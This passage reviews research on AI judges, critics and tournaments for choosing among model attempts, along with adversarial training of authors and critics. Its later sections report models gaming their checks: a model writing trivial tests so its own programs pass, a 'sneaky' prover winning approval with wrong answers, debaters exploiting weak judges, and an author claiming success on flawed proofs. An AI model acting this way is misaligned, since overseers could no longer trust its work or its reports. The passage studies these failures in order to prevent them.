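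*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism among four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgments, and no judge rated its own answers. If a judge's verdict changed when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie.

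Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. In all four families, the family's own judge gave more support, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. This comparison accounts for differences in answer quality, which can distort the simpler test of whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than it supports the others. On the simpler test, Qwen looked heavily biased, with a difference of 16 points, and Yi looked fair, but the Qwen answers were the strongest in the group and the Yi answers the weakest. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7 per cent support, while the other judges gave them 42.1 per cent.

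The family effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for answer length, style or the preferences of human raters. It may come from familiarity, since text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, token for token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61 per cent, though Awuni and colleagues treat this as an association and don't claim that predictability causes the preference. Answer order was a bigger problem than family for these judges, which chose a different winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order changed.

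*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that reviews complete sessions between coding agents and a simulated user, provides evidence on newer models and longer work. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each worked through a set of Java tasks, then judged the same pairs of sessions on five qualities. They named different winners in 23 per cent of 157 comparisons. Each judge preferred its own family's agent in 18 per cent of all comparisons, and the other family's in 5 per cent.

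Each judge was the same model as one of the agents, so the test can't distinguish a judge favouring its model family from a judge favouring itself. The favouritism was strongest on "pleasantness", which covers how clear and helpful the agent was to work with. There were 11 disagreements in which each judge preferred its own side and none in which each preferred the other's, which accounts for half of the imbalance. On "pitfalls", which covers mistakes such as stopping too early or skipping checks, there was only one such disagreement. Pitfalls is the quality closest to a critic's real job, and it showed almost no favouritism, although the number of cases is small. Both judges rated the GPT-5.5 agent better on average.

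In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research agent. The judges could open the files each run produced but didn't know which model had done the work. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models. After adjustment for how strict each judge was and how well each model did with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own runs by 0.83 points on a ten-point scale, and Grok 4.5 favoured its own by 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family, second of the nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

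These results matter more for ranking models on a leaderboard than for choosing a critic. GPT-5.6 Sol was by far the strictest judge, and even its own runs got a lower score from it (7.90) than from the other two judges (8.01 and 8.20). It favoured itself only by scoring other models' runs lower still. If the aim is to avoid accepting faulty work, a strict critic from the same family may be more useful than a lenient one from a different family. However, Brueckner and colleagues had no expert scores for the runs, so they can't tell whether the strict judge was finding real faults or raising false alarms. They also can't tell whether it favoured its own runs because it recognised their style or because it disagreed with the other judges about quality.

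Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that a judge from the same model family as the agent it assessed didn't consistently favour that agent. The agent, from Amazon, uses an internal service's documentation to draft answers to support questions. Three judges from other developers checked 1,121 factual claims in its answers against human engineers' replies to the same questions. A fourth judge, from the same developer as the agent's model, checked the claims separately.

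| Verdict | Majority of three judges from other families | One judge from the agent's family |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 245 | 279 |
| Incorrect | 57 | 164 |
| Not covered by the engineer's reply | 813 | 678 |

The judge from the agent's family marked nearly three times as many claims incorrect as the panel did. It found 63 per cent of the claims it could check correct, compared with the panel's 81 per cent. When the judges chose between the agent's reply and the engineer's, the panel preferred the agent's in 150 of 192 cases and the same-family judge in 106. A third test compared the agent's answers before and after a correction to the documentation. The same-family judge chose the newer answer in 30 of 35 cases, and the panel in 25.

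This counts against the idea that a model is always lenient towards models from its own family, but it doesn't show that the related model was the better critic. The panel marked a claim incorrect only if at least two of its judges agreed, and all three agreed on just 39 per cent of the claims they rejected. A single judge from any family might have rejected many more. Masoero also checked a sample by hand and was more lenient about correctness than the panel, so some of the extra rejections are probably false alarms. The test was a fair way to detect favouritism, but it was a poor way to detect blind spots because the engineer's reply supplied the facts and the judge didn't have to notice errors from its own knowledge.

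Favouritism thus varies considerably between judges, and it is clearest when they express a preference. When a critic has to name a fault and show where it occurs, the stronger reason to use a different model family is that a critic from the same family may miss the fault entirely.

### A different critic may be a worse one

A user who insists on a critic from a different family may have to accept a weaker one, and the gap can be large. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about five times as many of the planted errors in astrophysics papers as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. In the example with 30 remaining faults, a critic from a different family has to notice at least 29 per cent of faults to match one from the author's own family, and more if the two families tend to miss some of the same faults.

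*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence that the quality of the models matters more than their variety. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models each answer a question and an aggregator model combines their answers. Li and colleagues replaced the mixture with repeated answers from the best model, a method they call Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores answers by how often a GPT-4 judge prefers them to reference answers, a mixture of six models scored 59.1, while six answers from the best of those models scored 65.7.

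Li and colleagues then tried three smaller models, one specialised in general knowledge, one in mathematics and one in code. On each subject, Self-MoA with six answers from the specialist beat all 13 mixtures of the three models. Even on a combined test designed to favour mixtures, only two of them beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. Across more than 200 experiments, they found that both the quality of the individual answers and their diversity improved the result, but quality had the greater influence, so adding a weaker model for the sake of diversity often lowered the score.

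Advocates of using a critic from a different model family can reply that combining answers is a different job from criticising them. An aggregator that receives one good draft and five poor ones may copy mistakes from the poor ones. A weak critic adds nothing to the work itself, and if it reports a bug that isn't there, the author can run the program and reject the finding. Checking its false alarms takes time, but one real, reproducible fault can make up for many of them. If the author has no way to confirm a finding, however, a weak critic's false alarms can mislead the author just as a poor draft can mislead an aggregator.

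The AlpacaEval mixture also combined models of very unequal strength. The best scored 53.1 alone and the worst 25.4, so any mixture included answers much worse than the best model's. When two developers have models of similar strength, a user can change families without giving up much quality. The winning system also used two families. WizardLM-2, a Microsoft model, wrote the repeated answers, and a Qwen model read and combined them. Li and colleagues still found gains, though smaller ones of 2 to 3 points, when one model did both.

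There is less direct evidence on criticism, but it points towards mixing model families. Song's follow-up favoured a mixed pair of critics over two Claude sessions, and the cross-family stage of *Refute-or-Promote*, a multi-stage review procedure, found errors in 3 of 19 approved fixes. Neither result shows whether the second model helped because it came from another family or because it was good at finding those faults.

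None of these studies compares equally able critics from inside and outside the author's model family on long agent tasks. Podivilov and colleagues come closest, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar scores and the sessions were long, but they measured which agent each judge preferred, not how many faults each judge caught. A proper test would start with two critics, one from the author's family and one from outside it, that find the same share of faults in work by unrelated authors. Both would then review the author's long sessions, and the researchers would count the real faults and false alarms each reported.

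A developer can run a rough version of this test themselves. Bugs that users found after release are ones that a particular author and the critics that reviewed its work missed. The developer can run several candidate critics on the code as it was before those bugs were fixed, along with some code known to be sound, to see which critic finds that author's faults without too many false alarms. The results are a better guide than which company made the critic, which explained little of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

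## The case for tournaments between attempts

A critic has to decide whether a single piece of work is good enough. In a tournament, a judge only has to choose the better of two attempts in each match, and the results determine which attempt the author submits.

A judge that can't reliably score a single attempt may still be able to pick the better of two. A lenient judge might give both attempts eight out of ten, but its leniency applies to both and largely cancels out when it has to choose between them.

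Comparing rival attempts also helps expose their faults. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics competition. The problem asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be placed around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. One attempt fixes the 7 in place, finds 8 arrangements and stops. Another finds the same 8 and multiplies by the seven positions the 7 could take, which gives 56. Either might look sound alone, but they differ only at the last step, so a judge comparing them only has to decide which one handles rotations correctly. With programs, the comparison can also supply a test. If a task has one right output for each input and two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong.

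### Formats and ratings

In a knockout, or single-elimination, tournament, the loser of each match drops out. Eight attempts need only seven matches, but one wrong verdict can remove the best attempt. In double elimination, an attempt drops out after its second loss, so eight attempts need 14 or 15 matches. A round-robin compares every attempt with every other, and the attempt with the most wins comes first. This takes n(n − 1)/2 matches for n attempts, or 28 for eight. A Swiss tournament is a compromise that pairs attempts with similar records for a fixed number of rounds. Eight attempts need 12 matches over three rounds.

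When new attempts keep arriving, designers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If d is the opponent's rating minus the attempt's own, the attempt's expected result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score, E, of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After the match, the attempt's rating changes by k(S − E), where S is the actual result and k sets how quickly ratings move. With k = 32, an attempt gains 16 points for beating an equal and 24 for beating an opponent rated 200 points higher, and the opponent loses the same number. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) rated debating systems this way and found that a newcomer's ranking became fairly stable after about 15 debates. Elo ratings only compare attempts with each other, so one attempt will have the highest rating even if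 all of them are wrong.

### A knockout of eight attempts

Suppose that one of eight attempts is right, and that the judge picks it over a wrong one 80 per cent of the time. The right attempt has to win three matches, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random pick. If two of the eight are right, the chance that one of them wins rises to 74 per cent, because one can still win after the other is eliminated.

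Now let the judge vote five times on each match, with the majority deciding. If the votes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.942.

The single right attempt then wins 0.942³, or 84 per cent, of tournaments.

Five votes from one model are unlikely to be independent, because they share its blind spots. Suppose the judge always picks the wrong attempt in one match in ten, and is right 89 per cent of the time in the others. Its overall accuracy is still 80 per cent, but five votes raise the right attempt's chance of winning the tournament only to about 70 per cent. No number of votes could raise it above 73 per cent (0.9³). If all five votes were always the same, the chance would stay at 51 per cent, as with a single vote.

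### How far more attempts and votes can go

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved that a knockout can become as reliable as anyone likes under certain assumptions. Let g be the chance that one attempt is right, and c the chance that one vote favours the right attempt over a wrong one. With N attempts, K votes per match and r rounds, the chance of a wrong winner is at most

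(1 − g)^N + r × e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²).

The term (1 − g)^N is the chance that no attempt is right, and the rest is an upper limit on the chance that the judge eliminates a right one. Both shrink exponentially as N and K grow. If g is one in eight and c is 0.8, then 32 attempts with 40 votes per match bring the combined limit below 2 per cent, using about 1,270 calls to the model.

More attempts are enough on their own, even with one vote per match. Right attempts win most of their matches against wrong ones, so their share of the field grows each round. If the share is p, in the next round it is at least p + (2c − 1)p(1 − p). With the same values of g and c, the winner is right 40 per cent of the time with 8 attempts, 82 per cent with 64 and 96 per cent with 256. (The figure for eight is below the 51 per cent in the earlier example because sometimes none of the eight is right.)

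The proof assumes that the author has some chance of solving the particular problem, that votes and attempts are independent, and that c is above 0.5 for *every* pair of a right and a wrong attempt. The last condition is hard to meet because it fails if the judge reliably prefers even one kind of wrong attempt to a right one, and generating more attempts raises the chance that one of that kind enters the tournament.

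On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 improved from 45 to 55 per cent accuracy with 64 attempts. On the problems that seemed to meet the assumptions, accuracy in new runs rose from 55 to 80 per cent before levelling off. The knockout worked well on engineering questions, where the judge could compare two chains of reasoning. Chen and colleagues expect less from it on subjects such as philosophy, where a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge gains little from seeing two answers.

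They also tested a league, in which each attempt plays several opponents and the one with the best average result wins. A league can still pick a right attempt when the judge always gets certain pairs wrong, as long as some right attempt has a better average than every wrong one. In practice it was about as accurate as the knockout, and four or five opponents per attempt worked nearly as well as all 15.

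A knockout can also succeed where a vote among the attempts fails. If the author gives the right answer 45 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 46 per cent of the time, a large enough vote will almost always choose the wrong one. A knockout may still choose the right one if its judge can tell the two apart. On GPQA, the mixture's knockout with 8 attempts, which took about 40 model calls, beat a vote among 64 attempts.

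*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example from election theory. Three of seven voters rank A first, two rank B first and two rank C first, so A wins the vote. But four of the seven rank B above A, and five rank B above C, so B would beat either one head to head. The paper's own method compares the model's confidence in its attempts, without a judge, and improved accuracy by about 2 per cent over voting.

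### Judging one aspect at a time

Guan and Du tried to make the votes less alike. In their knockout tournament of eight attempts, five judges vote on each match, each judging one aspect, such as logical soundness, edge cases or use of units. The judges are copies of GPT-5-mini with different instructions, and they compare attempts by a larger model, GPT-5.2.

To find out what the aspects contributed, they also ran knockouts in which they asked the judge only which attempt was better, either once or five times per match. Another comparison kept the five aspects but had the judges approve or reject each attempt separately. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with GPT-5.2 as author. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard academic questions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

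| How the answer was chosen | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Five aspects, each attempt judged alone | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, one general vote | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 59.3 |
| Knockout, five general votes | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

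Using five general votes instead of one added only 1 to 3 points, as we would expect if the judge kept repeating its mistakes. Using five aspects added another 4 to 13 points. Some of that gain may have come from telling the judge what to look for, which could help even if the votes stayed correlated.

Guan and Du's results count against the simplest version of the tournament view, because comparing attempts in pairs was an improvement only when combined with judging by aspect. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as authors on five tasks each, the knockout with five general votes beat the most common answer in 4 of 10 cases and beat judging each attempt alone by aspect in 1 of 10. The knockout that used aspects did best in 14 of 15 cases, including those with the small model Qwen3-8B as author. Some of its leads are small, such as the lead of three problems out of 93 over separate judgments on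 HMMT in the table. It can also use up to four times as much input text as separate judgments, and it is slower because each round has to wait for the one before.

### The order of presentation

Guan and Du put every question to the judge twice, with the attempts in opposite orders, because judges often favour an attempt for its position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often reversing the order produced an inconsistent verdict on 1,120 pairs. The rate was 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 per cent for a small Qwen model and 76 per cent for a small Llama model.

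The direction of the bias also varies, so no fixed correction will work for every judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini had no significant preference overall. In Guan and Du's tests, GPT-5-mini favoured the second of two GPT-5.2 attempts about two thirds of the time.

A judge's verdict carries very little information if it changes with the order in which a pair is shown. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answers on 47 to 51 per cent of the pairs where the order mattered, no better than tossing a coin. Guan and Du therefore lose almost no information by replacing an inconsistent verdict with a random choice, though judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. On pairs where the order did not matter, the judges agreed with the reference answers 60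 to 69 per cent of the time, so a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

Designers have tried remedies that take less computation. Randomising the order evens out the bias over many matches but gives little protection in a knockout, where one bad verdict can eliminate a good attempt. *Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether a simple classifier can use the judge's internal activations to predict, after one judgment, whether reversing the order would change the verdict. The classifier did better than a method that used only other features of that judgment, but it needs access to the judge's internals. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the effect of order as part of the statistical model that turns match results into ratings, much as a football rating can allow for home advantage.

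Returning to individual scores doesn't solve the problem, because judges that score against a list of criteria are sensitive to the order of the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed the top candidate on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts.

### Circular preferences and the choice of format

A judge may prefer attempt A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a knockout among the three, the draw then decides the winner. A round-robin at least shows the cycle, because each attempt has one win. Elo ratings hide it, since one number per attempt can't show that each beat one of the others.

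A circle of preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is harmless if all three answers are right or all three are wrong, because it makes no difference which one wins. If only A is right, preferring C to A is a mistake that could lead the tournament to pick a wrong answer.

Better judges produce fewer circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o produced fewer than Llama 3.1 8B. But having the judge reason step by step made its comparisons both more accurate and more circular, so the number of circles is an imperfect measure of a judge's quality. *ELSPR* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to reduce circles by rewording the question, in which six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. In Guan and Du's tournaments, each judge's preferences were free of circles in 89 to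 98 per cent of triples.

Redrawing the bracket at random also made little difference to the scores. On the chess task with GPT-5.2, five draws gave scores between 68.7 and 71.3 per cent. Guan and Du then compared formats on that task. The average attempt was right 57 per cent of the time. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 80 per cent of problems, the most any format could achieve.

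| Format | Matches for eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 75.7% |

Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the benefit of a full round-robin. That seems generous, since the knockout achieved 56 per cent of the possible improvement over an average attempt and the round-robin 81 per cent. A user who can run four times as many matches might well prefer the round-robin. On a second task, choosing the best chess move, double elimination was slightly better than the knockout for Gemini and slightly worse for GPT-5.2.

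No tournament format can pick a right answer when every attempt is wrong. GPT-5.2 made 16 attempts at each HMMT problem, and on 57 per cent of problems none was right. The tournament still named a winner each time. When there was a right attempt, one nearly always won, and the judges passed over a right attempt on only about 1 per cent of all problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on knowledge, when there was a right attempt, one won only 55 per cent of the time. More attempts can reduce the number of tournaments without a right entry, but someone still has to check the winner before accepting it.

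### Gold at the informatics olympiad

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, contestants receive six problems divided into subtasks. They may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems under the same submission limit, using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

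The model first writes 5,000 programs for each subtask. It also writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The system keeps an input if at least 75 per cent of the checkers accept it, and continues until it has 100 inputs. It then runs all the candidate programs on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs.

Each group enters its program with the longest reasoning behind it in a partial round-robin, where it plays ten randomly chosen opponents. The model judges every match, and each program appears first in about half of its matches. The system ranks the groups by number of wins and submits programs from the top-ranked groups.

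GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600. Random selection from the same programs scored 300, and ranking the groups by size did no better. Favouring the groups whose outputs agreed most with those of other programs scored 314. Correct programs are rare on problems this hard, so the most common behaviour is often wrong. The tournament beat the best of these alternatives by more than 130 points, although the result comes from a single run.

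A judge that reads code and reasoning can pick the most persuasive attempt instead of the best one. Samadi and colleagues warn that code style, length and the quality of the explanation may sway it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes another risk, a preference for familiar-sounding text. The danger grows with the number of attempts, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that looks convincing. GenCluster's score rose from 332 to 447 as the pool grew from 50 programs to 5,000, but it also fell further behind the best score available in the pool.

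The contest limits the harm because the official grader runs every submitted program, so the judge only has to produce a good shortlist. In 35 of 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 groups. Few tasks outside competitions come with a reliable grader and 50 chances to use it. The method also takes a lot of compute, using about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and as many again for the tournament.

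### Google's AI co-scientist

Scientific hypotheses have no such grader, and testing one in a laboratory can take months. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses a tournament to decide which hypotheses deserve a scientist's time. A scientist states a research goal, and agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses and review them using web searches.

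Each new hypothesis enters the tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. When two highly rated hypotheses meet, the ranking agent simulates a scientific debate over several turns before it picks a winner. For lower-rated pairs, it makes a single comparison. Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and its versions compete as new entries, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. A third agent summarises what tends to win and lose, and the system adds the summary to the other agents' instructions. Unlike competition used for training, this doesn't change the model itself.

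Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses eventually had higher ratings than the experts' own best guesses. But the agents revise hypotheses using feedback from the tournament that rates them, so ratings may have risen partly because the hypotheses became tailored to the judge. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

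The results from human judges were less impressive. Experts ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 of the goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5. Results can also change with the model used as judge. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas from a different pair of systems. On one measure, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the first system 77 per cent of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 34 per cent, though both scored it higher than the second on average across all measures.

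Gottweis and colleagues report that debate made the ranking of good hypotheses more accurate and reduced the effect of presentation order, compared with simply asking for a choice. Web search made the reviewing agent less likely to mistake familiar ideas for new ones. For ideas that researchers had already published, the agent's novelty score was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

The laboratory results are mixed but encouraging. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions. Three inhibited leukaemia cells, and two had little or no effect on the cells tested. One of the three, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial with heavily treated patients. The researchers also tested three suggestions with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, and only one, KIRA6, was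 effective. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against non-cancerous control cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control cells were.

In work on liver scarring, the system proposed three targets and drugs to act on them. The drugs for two of the targets reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. In a third test, its top-ranked hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. Journals published both studies in 2025.

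These successes show that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but they are weak evidence that the tournament picks the best ones. The drugs and liver targets came from near the top of the rankings, and experts then chose among them. To evaluate the tournament itself, researchers would also have to test a random sample of low-ranked hypotheses in the laboratory.

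## The case for training authors and critics against each other

A tournament judge has the habits of its underlying model, as does a critic with a fresh context or from another model family. If the model tends to approve plausible work, prompting it to be more sceptical may only produce more complaints. Advocates of adversarial training want to change these habits by rewarding a critic for finding real faults, and an author for work in which the critic can't find any, over thousands of examples.

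They do this with reinforcement learning. A model attempts the same task several times, a reward function gives each attempt a number, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each reward R with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

A = (R − μ) / σ.

If two of eight programs pass their tests and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the passing programs get an A of +1.73 and the failing ones get −0.58. Training then makes programs like the passing ones more likely and programs like the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing, so a player in a training game needs an opponent that it beats only some of the time. The model also learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks that the designer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

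### The game

*RLAC* (2025), from a UC Berkeley lab, presents a simple version of the game. The author receives a task and writes an output. The critic reads both and names one requirement that the output probably fails, such as handling an empty list. A validator separate from both models then checks whether the output meets that requirement. If it fails, the critic scores 1 and the author 0. If it passes, the scores are reversed.

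Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a for task s meets requirement c, and 0 otherwise. An output is right only if it meets every requirement, which means that the lowest value of R over all requirements is 1. Training therefore aims for

max (over authors) min (over critics) of the average R(s, a, c).

A real program may have infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check every requirement. The critic instead learns where this particular author tends to fail.

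The validator's verdicts can come from running a program, or from a known answer, an encyclopaedia, a human expert or another model. How well the game works depends on how accurate they are. When the Berkeley researchers replaced the verdicts with random ones in a test on writing biographies, the share of the author's claims that were correct was slightly lower after training than before.

### What a critic should earn

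The table shows four ways to reward a critic, assuming that the author always claims its work is finished. Agreeing with the author therefore means approving the work.

| The critic earns reward for | Reporting a real fault | Reporting an invented fault | Approving faulty work | Approving sound work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every complaint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeing with the author | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
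| Confirmed faults | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed faults, with a fine for invented ones | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If a critic gets a reward of 1 for every complaint, it learns to invent faults, because inventing one is easier than finding one and the reward is the same. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with the author, it does best by approving everything without reading it.

Rewarding a critic only for confirmed faults removes the incentive to invent them, but complaints are still never penalized, so the critic has no reason to approve. This does little harm in RLAC's training, where a validator checks every complaint, but it would be a problem in a critic whose reports go straight to an author.

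If a critic earns one point for reporting a real fault and is fined one point for a false alarm, it expects to gain q − (1 − q) from a report, where q is the probability it assigns to the fault being real. This is positive only if q is above one half. With a fine of x points, reporting is worthwhile only if q is above x/(1 + x), so a fine of 3 requires 75 per cent confidence. A designer can therefore raise the fine where false alarms do more harm and lower it where missed faults do.

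Something like the second row happens when one model plays both roles. *Code-A1* (2026) reports that a model that writes both programs and their tests can write trivial tests so that its own programs pass. Hiding the program from the tester prevents this but makes the tests generic, so they miss bugs specific to that program. Code-A1 instead trains two separate models. The author earns reward for passing tests and the tester for exposing defects, so the tester can safely read the code. Authors trained this way matched or outperformed authors trained on human-annotated tests.

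### Three experiments from 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, choosing bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of each program, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that they would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

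Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time when reviewing ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs than they did, and settings that made it catch more real bugs also made it report more false ones. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues suggested that models, instead of people, could insert the bugs, and later researchers have adopted that idea.

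Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained the author as well as the critic in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The author solved school mathematics problems with known answers, and the critic was a much smaller model. The author earned reward for convincing the critic, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. After each round the researchers trained a new critic on solutions from both roles, and over the rounds the sneaky author needed more and more training to fool it.

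Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people could follow the solutions, so they gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When the author trained only for right answers, its solutions became hard to read, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful author's solutions stayed as easy to check as they had been at the start. It solved more problems than before, but fewer than the author trained only for right answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

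They also tried rewarding the author only for the critic's approval. In the early rounds, the author learned to win approval with wrong answers, until fewer than 20 per cent of its solutions were right. Training the critic on those answers generally delayed this collapse in later rounds. A critic as large as the author did badly in the main game, possibly because an author that closely resembles its critic can predict the critic's mistakes. If so, that is another reason to choose a dissimilar critic.

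A newer design tries to avoid the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a separate translator learns to rewrite the solution in a form a critic can check. The rewritten solutions appear easier to follow, with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers have not yet tested them on human readers.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to debate in the way Irving and colleagues had proposed. Two copies of the model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in the answer it defended, so training the debaters did not require anyone to know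 the right answer. The judge chose the right answer about 4 percentage points more often after the debaters were trained.

A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. It quoted less from the story and repeated itself more, while the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much as before. Yet the debaters' attacks on each other seemed to add little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77 per cent after a debate and 75 per cent after reading arguments for both answers by models that never saw each other's case. The experiment therefore supports showing a judge both sides, but it is weak evidence that having the two sides rebut each other helps.

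By 2026 researchers had extended debate training to mathematics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews this work and reports that training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debaters exploited a weak, unchanging judge less than models given standard training on AI feedback did, but exploitation remains an unsolved problem.

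### Checking the critic's criticisms

A proof in ordinary language has no final answer to look up, and a proof can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic for such proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The critic listed the faults it saw and predicted the score. If the experts' score was s and the critic's was s′, the critic earned

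1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this rule, a critic that gives a bad proof a score of 0 but invents the reason still gets the full reward. DeepSeek therefore trained a second critic, using experts' ratings of the first one's reviews, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The first critic's reward became the product of its score's accuracy and the second critic's rating, so inventing a fault now reduces the reward even when the score is right. The average rating of its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second critic gave those ratings and had also supplied part of the reward, so independent experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

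DeepSeek then used the critic to train an author. When the researchers asked the author to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even where the critic easily found flaws. They changed the reward to

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the author's own review).

The review's score depends on whether the author predicts the critic's verdict and describes the faults accurately. An author therefore scores higher by admitting a failure than by hiding it, and higher still by repairing the proof. A worthless proof scores 0 if the author calls it perfect, and 0.24 if the author admits that it is worthless and correctly explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate review scores 1.

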